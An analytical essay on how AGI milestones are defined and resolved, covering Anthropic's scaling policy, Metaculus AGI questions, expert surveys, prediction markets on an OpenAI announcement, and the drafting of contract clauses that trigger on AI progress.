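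But Anthropic still judges itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report, and the board and the Trust have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors create. The company also has a large interest in the answer, which could bias its judgment in either direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its share prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan. Admitting that AI has doubled the pace of research brings extra duties and scrutiny, but it could also impress investors just before a share sale.

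METR's involvement reduced this problem but did not remove it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety reason, since helping competitors go faster would make the danger worse, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

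The removed material includes METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the study but wants Congress to demand the full version. That would let public officials check the evidence without other companies seeing it.

Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes each new version with a list of differences. Publishing the differences makes changes much easier to notice than a gradual shift in what people mean by AGI. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was already considering another update, to preserve human control over the development of future models.

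The biggest change so far came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a pledge to stop training under certain conditions. Under the old policy, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic also argued that nobody could yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough.

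*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replies that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be true, because people often rely on promises they know could change.

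Competition is a good reason for a company not to promise a pause that no other company will join. It is a weaker reason to loosen the rules on how the company measures and reports what its models can do, because an accurate report doesn't slow its research. Competition could justify redacting the report, but not stating a milder conclusion in the public version than in the private one.

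## Forecasting questions about when AGI arrives

A forecasting question is harder to revise than a company's safety policy, because changing the rules after people have bet would be unfair to whoever was ahead. The rules that decide how a question is settled are called resolution criteria. For AGI, they are usually a list of tests that a machine must pass, each respondent's own judgment of what counts, or a company's announcement that it has built an AGI. People who agree on everything AI will be able to do in 2028 may still give very different dates for AGI if their questions use different criteria.

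### The four tests for "weakly general AI"

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events for points instead of money, and which combines their forecasts into a community prediction. In January 2020 one of its users, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date of the first AI system that was general in a modest sense. The rules, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, require one system to do four things that a typical college-educated person could supposedly do easily:

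1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense.
3. Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working only from images of the pages, and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

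In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. His count is reasonable if the question is whether AI can do this sort of thing, but too generous under the rules as written.

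The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest. Its silver award was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation, and nobody ever won it. The contest has not run since 2019, so a system now has to pass a test "of the type" it used. Metaculus administrators took the standard to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in earlier contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates this the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one where somebody is trying to make the system fail.

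The best-known evidence that GPT-4.5 can pass the Turing test comes from a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Judges chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges chose it as the person 73% of the time. That is a clear pass by Turing's 1950 standard, but the judges were students and paid online participants, few of whom would have known what mistakes language models tend to make. Someone who wanted a longer test with expert judges could fairly reject the result.

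A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun whose meaning can only be worked out with common sense. In "the lorry couldn't go under the bridge because it was too tall", "it" is the lorry, but if the last word is changed to "low", "it" is the bridge. GPT-3 got close to 90% on the original set but less than 78% on WinoGrande, the harder set used as an example in the question. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande, and Google reported 90.9% for PaLM 2 in 2023, so machines seem to have met this condition, though later than Mollick's account implies.

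GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 or so that the question requires. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is harder to meet. In 2020 it was a sensible way to stop a system from passing by memorising old exams. Leading models have since been trained on a large part of the public web, where SAT papers and their answers are easy to find. Developers do not publish the full contents of their training data, but it almost certainly includes more than ten exams. Read literally, the condition excludes even models that can prove new theorems. A company could train a model without the papers, but it would have little reason to. A sensible judge might accept a new exam, written after the model was trained, as equally good evidence.

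Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 game about collecting keys and avoiding traps in a pyramid. Early game-playing programs learned from their scores, and they failed at it because a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything. A hundred hours of play is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. Uber's Go-Explore, the first program to get through the game reliably, needed billions of frames and could not have taken the SAT.

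A current model might well manage it. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of nearly all of ARC Prize's puzzle games, which it had never seen. But Montezuma's Revenge is famous, and any large model will have been trained on descriptions of its rooms. The rules require the system to learn from "just visual inputs" but don't specify whether training on a walkthrough breaks that condition. The tester would also have to pause the game while the model decided what to do, which seems to be allowed because the limit is "the equivalent of" 100 hours of real-time play.

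Finally, all four abilities have to belong to a single "unified" system that can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or report on its progress in the game. The rule was meant to exclude four specialist programs bundled together, and a language model easily satisfies that purpose. But Mollick's list has a different model for each of the three tests, so it doesn't show that any one model passes them all. The boundary of a "system" is also less clear in modern products, because many of them pass requests from one model to another or call outside programs.

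A developer could remove most of these doubts by running one model on all four tasks and publishing the results. The rules would even accept a "confident credible statement" from the developer that its system can do them. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, so a vote in 2028 could date the arrival of weakly general AI to 2026.

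### The stricter question

Anyone who thought these tests too easy could use a second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened that August. Its conditions are "all completable by at least some humans", in the wording that Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies for its own market, and they are much harder to meet:

- The system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which either side can send text, images and audio.
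- It has to assemble a detailed model car from the instructions, using a robot body.
- It has to average 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and get at least 75% in every subject.
- It has to solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

The car requirement keeps physical work in the definition, though most definitions of AGI have dropped it. A system could therefore outperform every scientist and programmer while the question stayed open for years because robots couldn't yet do the car task.

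The rule about MMLU has a different flaw. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues checked samples of its questions and found errors in more than half of those on virology. If the official answers are wrong often enough, a system that knew virology perfectly would score below 75% and fail, while one that had memorised the answer key would pass. The question's author could not have known this in 2020. A fixed list of tests protects forecasters from changes in what people mean by AGI, but it also preserves any mistakes in the tests.

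### Why the forecast date moved later

The community median is the date by which forecasters collectively give the event a 50% chance of having happened. In early 2020, the median for weakly general AI was around 2050. By October 2022 it had fallen to 2028, and The Decoder later reported a median of January 2026. At one point it was 18 October 2025, according to the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* It then began to shift to later dates.

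| Date of the figures | Weakly general AI | Months away | General AI (stricter question) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 22–24 | |
| 22 February 2025 | | | 4 April 2030 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 | |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 | |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 | June 2033 |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | 25 | August 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 |
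| Between late July and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10–13 | 8 November 2030 |

The column of months is more informative than the dates. From around New Year 2025 to June 2026, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was always about two years away, so the forecast date moved later by roughly the 18 months that had passed.

The median forecast date can move later without anybody becoming more pessimistic. Suppose forecasters think there is a 2.9% chance each month that the question will be settled. The chance that it stays open for 24 months is then about 50%, so the median is two years away. If a year passes with the question still open and forecasters still think the monthly chance is 2.9%, the median is again two years away, which is one year later than the original date.

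That arithmetic explains how the date moved but not why the monthly chance stayed so low while AI was improving quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

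Forecasters might have lost confidence in AI regardless of the results. The stricter question offers a way to test this explanation, since a general loss of confidence should delay both dates. The explanation fits February to October 2025, when the strict median moved more than three years later. It fits badly after that, because between October 2025 and June 2026 the strict median moved about four months earlier while the weak one moved eight months later.

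Doubt about the rules is a better explanation for those eight months. As models improved, the answer depended less on whether AI could do the four tasks and more on whether anyone would test one system on all of them, and whether Anthony's panel would excuse the SAT papers. On the Manifold market, one trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 "because of 'Montezuma's revenge' and 'unified system' requirements". But a few traders' comments are weak evidence of what some 1,700 forecasters on another site were thinking. The reasons listed on Metaculus itself, which include a war over Taiwan and a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, don't help much either.

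A change in who was forecasting could also have contributed. The total number of people who had answered the weak question grew only from 1,554 to about 1,700 between the turn of 2025 and June 2026. But Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a fairly small group of active users could have moved the median.

The latest figures from Metaculus reverse the trend. The weak median is more than nine months earlier than it was in June, and the strict median is more than two years earlier. Because both moved in the same direction, the most likely cause is that forecasters changed their minds about AI in general, but Astra may not be the reason they did. The figures date from between late July and late October, and they give a one-in-four chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 23 September 2026. Forecasters would be less likely to choose that date after it had passed, although the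 backdating rule makes it possible.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) still listed the weak question as pending on 4 September, the day after Astra's release.

A late verdict would also distort other forecasts. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligence, and the median forecast in the latest figures was about 28 months. If the official date for weak AGI is a year late because nobody has run the Atari test, the interval becomes a year shorter even though neither technology has changed. Citing the shorter interval as evidence of an intelligence explosion would be a mistake.

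### Surveys that leave the judgement to respondents

In most surveys, researchers describe a milestone and each respondent decides what would count as reaching it, with no panel or official verdict. This avoids relying on outdated tests, but small changes in the description can greatly change the answers.

The clearest example is a late-2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers randomly assigned most respondents to forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The others forecast "full automation of labour", when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible rather than when employers would adopt it. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports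 that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but the respondents put it 69 years later.

*Futures of Intelligence* attributes the gap to "definitional choice alone". Because respondents were randomly assigned, a gap this large is unlikely to have arisen because one group contained more optimists. But the questions also differed in what came before the forecast. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to predict when machines could replace particular workers, such as surgeons and lorry drivers, and to name an occupation that might be among the last to go. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably made full automation seem more distant. People asked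 about "every task" may instead have pictured the kind of task researchers usually test AI on. The survey shows that the way researchers ask about the milestone greatly affects forecasts, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the definition itself.

This makes it misleading to cite 2047 as the year when experts expected AGI. A writer could also have cited 2116, the same survey's forecast for full automation. Since the previous survey, in 2022, the forecast for HLMI had come forward 13 years, from 2060, and the forecast for full automation 48 years, from 2164. The gap between the two forecasts was still larger than either change. Someone comparing an older survey about tasks with a newer one about occupations could easily conclude that researchers had become less optimistic about AI when they had become more optimistic.

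The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents had seen GPT-4 but not the later reasoning models or the systems that solve famous problems in mathematics.

Other parts of a survey's wording can move the date. Suppose researchers ask when machines will outperform people in every mainly non-physical job, and tell respondents to assume this will happen by 2100. One respondent puts the chance at 40% by 2050, 40% between 2050 and 2100, and 20% later or never. The assumption rules out the last 20%, which moves that person's median from a later year to 2050, because 40 is half of the remaining 80.

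The word "every" can also make the forecast date much later. If machines surpassed accountants, lawyers and programmers in 2030 but took until 2050 to surpass psychotherapists, they would reach the milestone in 2050, long after most of the economic disruption had begun. A respondent who gives a late date may still expect major changes before then.

The choice of respondents matters even when the wording is clear. If superforecasters keep underestimating AI as they did in Todd's comparison, a survey of them will give dates that are too late.

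### Markets on what OpenAI will announce

A third type of question depends on whether a company claims to have achieved AGI, which avoids both tests and private judgement. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, let people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 12 cents therefore implies a probability of about 12%, ignoring fees and the cost of tying up money.

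Polymarket's contract pays if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company" announces by the end of 2026 that OpenAI has created AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) gives the full rules, under which official information from OpenAI is the primary source, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts. On 3 June 2026, the price was 12% and total trading volume was only about $78,000, which is very little for such a well-known question.

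ClearMarket, a service that grades how clearly markets are worded, gave this one a C, partly because the rules list several sources but don't specify which takes precedence if they conflict. Polymarket decides the outcome through a procedure run by UMA, a cryptocurrency project. An approved user proposes an answer, others can challenge it by putting up a deposit, and holders of UMA's tokens vote if the dispute continues. The voters don't need to know anything about AI, since they decide by reading the rule and news reports.

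Kalshi's rule is shorter. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, the contract pays if OpenAI announces by a given date that it has attained AGI, with the "outcome verified from OpenAI". Prices in April 2026 implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Because the title refers to achieving AGI rather than announcing it, a reader who saw only the title and the prices would misunderstand what traders were forecasting.

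Neither contract defines AGI. Under these rules, OpenAI can announce AGI using whatever definition it likes, so traders don't have to agree on whether "most" work means jobs or hours. Instead, they dispute what counts as an announcement.

### Whether Brockman's words counted

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally thought AGI had been reached, and welcomed them to the AGI era. It is unclear from public sources whether either market paid out as a result. Traders on each side could cite the rules to support their case.

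Someone holding a "yes" contract on Polymarket could argue that a company's president, speaking at its own press briefing, is an official representative. They could also cite The Next Web's headline that Brockman "says AGI has arrived", and Fried (2026), whose headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, attributes the statement to the company itself.

A trader holding "no" has the better case. Brockman offered only a personal opinion, and, as Siegler recounts, he did not say yes when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. OpenAI's launch post didn't mention AGI. The reporting wasn't a consensus either. Even the Axios article with the bold headline has a more cautious summary, in which executives say only that this "could" be the moment.

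The case for "no" is even stronger on Kalshi, where OpenAI must make the announcement and is the only source for verifying it. If the company's own post doesn't contain the claim, the only thing left to verify is the remarks of an executive who declined to call them a formal declaration.

A year earlier, Metaculus had resolved a similar question, whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI. The answer was no, even though Sam Altman had called GPT-5 "generally intelligent". Brockman went further than Altman, so that result does not settle the later question, but it suggests that judges require an explicit claim.

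Slightly different question wording could have reversed the outcome. A Manifold market, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, would have resolved YES if "a top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman" made the claim. If that market had still been open in September 2026, the same statement about the same model, "I do think we're there", would probably have been enough.

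### What the price of an announcement measures

Whether OpenAI announces AGI depends on what it builds, but also on what it wants to say. The two can be combined in many ways to produce the same price. Here are two traders who would both pay 12 cents for Polymarket's contract:

| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that OpenAI builds an AGI by the deadline | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that it announces one if it has built it | 75% | 18% |
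| Chance that it announces one if it hasn't | 5% | 3% |
| Chance of an announcement | 7.5% + 4.5% = 12% | 10.8% + 1.2% = 12% |

A sceptic might think AGI is unlikely but that OpenAI would be eager to announce it, while a believer might think AGI is likely but that OpenAI would keep quiet, perhaps to avoid lawsuits, new regulation or an argument about definitions. Both could accept the same price for a bet on whether OpenAI will announce AGI, so you can't tell from the price that they disagree about how likely AGI is.

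The price can also change when the technology doesn't. Until April 2026, declaring AGI could have affected billions of dollars in payments between OpenAI and Microsoft. One trader on the Manifold market expected no claim for several years because of the reported $100 billion profit test. Once the companies stopped tying payments to AGI, an announcement had much smaller financial consequences. That was a good reason to raise the estimated chance of an announcement, but not the chance that OpenAI would build a more capable machine. The change also made an announcement weaker evidence of AGI, since the company would have less to lose by exaggerating.

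Market prices for an AGI announcement have differed from forecasts of AGI's arrival. The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, while traders on Manifold thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. These figures are compatible because they cover different periods, and the Kalshi and Polymarket figure concerns only one company's public statements.

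OpenAI's staff could also know the answer before anyone else, because outsiders can study a model's test results but can't see the company's announcements in advance. The Information reported that companies were trying to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. An informed employee's trades would make the price a more accurate forecast of the announcement, but the price would still be weak evidence of whether the system qualified as AGI.

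Better forecasters would have the same limitation. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people at traditional forecasting questions, and complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are prone to "gaming resolution criteria". An AI forecaster with perfect judgement would still price Polymarket's contract by predicting what words Brockman would choose and how UMA's voters would interpret them. For Metaculus's weak question, it would have to predict whether anyone would have a language model play a 1984 video game.

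## Ways to write a trigger that depends on AI progress

Metaculus's question about weakly general AI depends on tests that nobody has run together, while Polymarket's contract depends on what OpenAI chooses to announce. Tests and announcements are two of the six main ways to make a consequence depend on AI progress. All six have weaknesses, and many agreements combine several.

| Form | Who can manipulate it | How it drifts | Cost of checking | Too early or too late? |
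|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration by an interested party | The party that makes it | With that party's interests | Almost none | Early if the party gains from a yes, late if it loses |
| Independent panel | Whoever chooses the members or controls the evidence | As members and expert opinion change | High | Usually late |
| Battery of tests | Developers who train for the tests | Questions leak and tests become outdated | Moderate to high | Early if one good score is enough, late if a system must pass everything |
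| Proxy threshold, such as training compute | Developers who stay just under the number | The same number comes to mean a different level of ability | Low for the developer, higher for outsiders | Early for harmless models, late for efficient dangerous ones |
| Named capability | The company, if it runs the tests and writes the threshold | Through revisions and changing baselines | High | Early if the company must rule the capability out, late if someone must prove it |
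| Fixed date | Nobody, unless the parties renegotiate | The date stays the same but AI may progress faster or slower than expected | None | Either, since it ignores progress |

The timing of a declaration depends on who benefits. Before October 2025, OpenAI could have freed itself from some of its obligations to Microsoft by declaring AGI, and TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the clause as one that only OpenAI could trigger. A company judging whether its own model is dangerous usually has an incentive to say no, because saying yes means more work and perhaps a delayed release. One remedy is to let the party that would lose from a declaration decide when to make it. People would believe a customer who announced that its own exclusive licence had ended, but the customer would have little reason to announce it.

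A fixed date works best as a backstop, because it ends the arrangement even if a panel never meets. The October 2025 terms, as Willison quotes them, set 2030 as the backstop for Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's research methods.

### Rules, standards and incomplete contracts

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not drive faster than 50 km/h", from standards, such as "do not drive dangerously". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) separates the two by when their details are decided. Lawmakers decide the details of a rule before people act, and a court decides those of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and enforce. People are also more likely to obey the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

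These costs help explain why AI laws use compute thresholds. Legislators choose the number once, and every developer can use it to plan. A vaguer standard, such as "take adequate care with dangerous models", would be quicker to write, but each company would have to guess what a court might later demand. But an AGI clause between two companies will apply at most once, so they have less reason to pay for a precise rule in advance.

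Kaplow also separates when a term's meaning is settled from how complex the term is. A contract that tells a panel to weigh twenty factors is complex, but neither company can be sure of the answer until the panel rules.

Economists say contracts are incomplete mainly because it is too expensive to plan for every possible future when writing them, and too expensive to prove some facts in court later. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) describes the choice between precise and vague wording as a choice about who selects the evidence, and when. If a contract requires a widget that weighs ten pounds, the parties have already chosen weight. If it requires a widget of "merchantable quality", a court will decide whether weight matters.

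Scott and Triantis expect parties to choose precise terms when a measure will stay accurate whatever happens, and vague terms when its accuracy depends on later events. Ten pounds will mean the same thing in ten years, but a test of general intelligence is much less likely to stay accurate. Metaculus's 2020 question, whose tests include Winograd schemas and a 1984 video game, is an example.

### Goodhart's law and the trouble with tests

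In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms identified by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. All four can affect a trigger:

- Regressional: the measure and the goal are only partly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will miss some of the best ones. Similarly, the model with the highest test score probably owes part of its lead to luck.
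- Extremal: the correlation breaks down outside the usual range. In people, skill at mathematics goes with a working memory, but GPT-5's scores broke that pattern.
- Causal: changing the measure does not change the goal. A company that doubles its profit by raising prices has not made its model more intelligent.
- Adversarial: someone games the measure, for example by training a model on questions like those in the test.

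The damage depends partly on how far a score can depart from the ability it is meant to measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a mathematical example in which pursuing the measure too hard becomes counterproductive when the gap between measure and goal is "heavy-tailed", meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare. For someone choosing a test, a few points gained by special training matter much less than the possibility that a weak system could get a nearly perfect score.

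Requiring a system to pass many tests makes the trigger harder to game, but can also delay it. The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, launched in 2017, had this problem. According to the Devex opinion piece *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back*, the facility's insurance paid out only if seven conditions were met at the same time. The Center for Global Development reports that it did not pay out during the 2019 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo because the rules required 20 deaths in a neighbouring country, and Uganda had recorded only a few.

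The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* calls the facility meticulously designed, but says it was slow and complex partly because payment depended on how fast cases were growing. The facility eventually paid $196 million for COVID-19.

Requiring a positive result on every test causes some delay, because each test can miss a real emergency. If each of seven tests has a 90% chance of detecting one, and their errors are unrelated, all seven will detect it only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Tests of AI abilities are likely to share some errors, which would raise the figure, but each extra requirement still gives a qualifying system another way to fail.

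*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) suggests rules that require both broad ability and stable performance. In its example, quarterly assessments would begin when a system scored above 60% on a weighted measure of ability and above 0.75 on an index of stability. These numbers are only templates. A stability requirement makes more sense for deciding whether a system can replace workers than for deciding whether it is dangerous, since a system that can design a weapon one time in five is a serious threat.

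No set of tests can be perfect. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves, for its formal definition of AGI, that no computer program can examine the code of every possible agent and always decide correctly whether that agent qualifies. But this result hardly limits contracts, because the parties need a verdict on only a few systems and can accept a small chance of error.

### Gallie's champions without a referee

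A panel can consider evidence that a fixed test leaves out, but its members may still disagree about what AGI means. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) uses an imaginary sport to illustrate such lasting disputes.

The sport resembles skittles, and each team has its own style, with one concentrating on speed and another on direction. There are no points, official judges or final matches, and "the champions" are the team that plays best. Each team's supporters claim the title for their own. All sides admire and imitate the same original team, but disagree about which features of its play mattered most. Gallie thought no general principle could decide between these claims, and that disputes about art, democracy and social justice were similar.

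"General intelligence" resembles "the champions" in that it is a form of praise, it covers many abilities that people rank differently, and new systems keep changing what counts as impressive. It is less clear that everyone is arguing about the same original example. Human intelligence is the obvious candidate, but the profit test reported in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement did not refer to it.

Gallie accepted that some endless disputes come from using one word for two different things. Someone worried about biological weapons and someone pricing a software licence may mean different things by "AGI". They don't need a shared definition, because the first can name a dangerous capability and the second a level of performance at work.

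A contract can give a panel the final decision on who gets paid without settling what general intelligence is. Sports leagues similarly use points, dates and referees to produce an undisputed champion, even if supporters of the losing side still believe their team plays better football.

### The framework of Aguilera Briones

The June 2026 paper by Aguilera Briones offers a five-step procedure for choosing between definitions. The procedure assesses how well a definition would help independent judges reach a verdict, not whether the definition is true.

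1. Fix the purpose. Here it is public judgement of whether a system is AGI. An early-warning system would need different priorities, because it should tolerate more false alarms.
2. Group definitions by what they count: performance on tasks, replacement of workers, position on a scale of abilities, a profile of human abilities, or efficiency in learning. A sixth position rejects any single threshold.
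3. Score an example from each group as high, partial or low on five criteria. Does it specify a test that a system could fail? Does it require breadth across fields chosen in advance? Does it state whether the system must act autonomously? Does it specify whom or what to compare the system with? Will verdicts from different years be comparable?
4. Audit who writes, certifies and may revise the definition, using the questions asked about the invented licence earlier. The audit has no score, because a definition can be sound even if its author benefits from it.
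5. Apply the definitions to a particular claim.

Aguilera Briones gives these scores and deliberately does not add them up:

| Example | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance, a composite definition | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
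| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The final step tests the earlier claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the task-performance definition could support this claim, and it has the lowest scores. The claim sounds stronger than it is because Hendrycks and colleagues also use the phrase "well-educated adult", but they require a system to match that adult in all ten abilities. Someone making the claim can use the same phrase but choose only the tasks on which machines do well.

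Aguilera Briones chose and scored the cases alone, acknowledges that nobody has tested whether independent scorers would agree, and discloses a professional interest in a related research programme. The lowest-scoring example is a composite that Aguilera Briones assembled from common formulations, and it scores badly partly because it names no tasks or comparison group. A published argument of the same kind, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, might score better.

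Some of the evidence is also out of date. The verdict under Chollet's definition relied on ARC-AGI-2 results from 2025, before leading models solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The audit is more useful than the scores to someone drafting a contract, because most of its questions have factual answers. The framework also separates how stable a rule is from who has the authority to change it. For instance, ARC Prize announces new versions of its test openly, but scores on successive versions are not comparable. A contract that names a test should also name the version.

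### Redrafting a one-line clause

Suppose that the invented Developer and Customer have agreed on this sentence:

> The Customer's exclusive licence ends when the Developer builds an AGI.

They could replace it with something like this:

> (1) The exclusive licence ends when the Panel finds that one of the Developer's AI systems has passed the Work Test, or on 31 December 2033, whichever comes first. (2) Schedule A lists 200 kinds of computer work, chosen in proportion to the wages American employers paid for them in 2026. A system passes if it does at least 160 of them as well as the median of 20 people who do that work for a living. It gets one attempt at each, no human help after the instructions, and a budget no larger than the median person's pay for the task. (3) The system must pass once on each of two sets of tasks that the Panel has written and kept secret. (4) Each party appoints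 one Panel member, and those two appoint a third. If they cannot agree within 30 days, a named arbitration body appoints the third. No member may have worked for, or own shares in, either party. (5) The Panel may consider only tests it has supervised, not forecasts, revenue, published scores or public statements. (6) The Developer may request a test once a year and must pay for it. If the Panel does not rule within 120 days, the licence continues. (7) The parties will review Schedule A in December 2029. They may change it only by written agreement, and only for later tests.

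The new clause does not mention AGI. It settles questions that OpenAI's Charter leaves open, including which year's economy counts, whether physical work matters and what "most" means. It fixes the kinds of work and the pass mark, but the test questions are new each time, so the Developer cannot train a system on the answers.

Requiring a system to pass twice makes it less likely to pass by luck. Suppose a system can do 78% of such tasks, just below the pass mark of 80%. If its results on each task are independent, it will get at least 160 out of 200 about 28% of the time. With one test a year for six years, it would have an 86% chance of passing at least once, even if it never improved. Having to pass two sets in a row cuts its chance in any one year to about 8%. But the rule also delays some systems that are good enough to pass. A system that can do 82% of the tasks would pass a single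 set about 80% of the time, but both sets only about 64% of the time.

Checking two sets of 200 tasks, with 20 people doing each task, requires 8,000 pieces of human work. At $200 each, that costs $1.6 million before grading, which is a small sum compared with a licence worth billions.

Several disputes could still arise:

- Graders may disagree about whether a legal brief or a design is as good as the median person's.
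- The Developer might submit a dozen specialist models behind one interface and call them one system.
- It could train specifically for the 200 kinds of work. Secret questions prevent memorisation, but a system could pass and still be bad at everything outside Schedule A.
- By 2029, employers may no longer pay people for some of the listed work. The party that benefits from the old list can refuse to change it.

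The draft also serves only the two companies. Only the Developer may request a test, because the Customer has no reason to want a positive finding. If the public depended on the finding, someone outside both companies would also need the right to request a test.

### When vagueness is worth keeping

A one-line clause may still be the better choice when the event seems remote. The parties would have to pay lawyers to draft a long definition immediately, but they would pay for a dispute only if one arose. Microsoft's executives regarded AGI as a fantasy in 2019, so a short definition was a reasonable way to save money at the time. A judge interpreting the clause later would also know more about AI than the people who wrote it. And because a short clause leaves the test to be chosen later, a developer cannot easily train a system to pass it.

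Vagueness can even discourage weak claims. In *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, Choi and Triantis (2010) studied clauses that let a buyer abandon a company takeover after a "material adverse change" in the target's business. Commentators had recommended replacing the phrase with numbers, such as a fall in revenue. But revenue can fall for a harmless reason or stay steady while the business deteriorates, so a numerical test can be wrong in either direction. If the buyer walks away under a vague clause, the seller must decide whether to pay for a lawsuit. Sellers who know their business is sound have more reason to sue because a court is more likely to agree with them, and this can deter buyers with weak claims.

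This works only if a lawsuit is expensive enough relative to the amount at stake. Suppose an AGI dispute costs $50 million to litigate and is worth $8 billion to the winner, the higher figure worked out earlier for a year's delay at OpenAI. Even a claim with a 1% chance of success is then worth bringing, because its expected value is $80 million. Choi and Triantis note that parties can reduce the stakes in advance, for example by agreeing on a fixed payment. Leaving an AGI clause vague could be safer if a verdict led to a modest payment instead of ending the whole licence.

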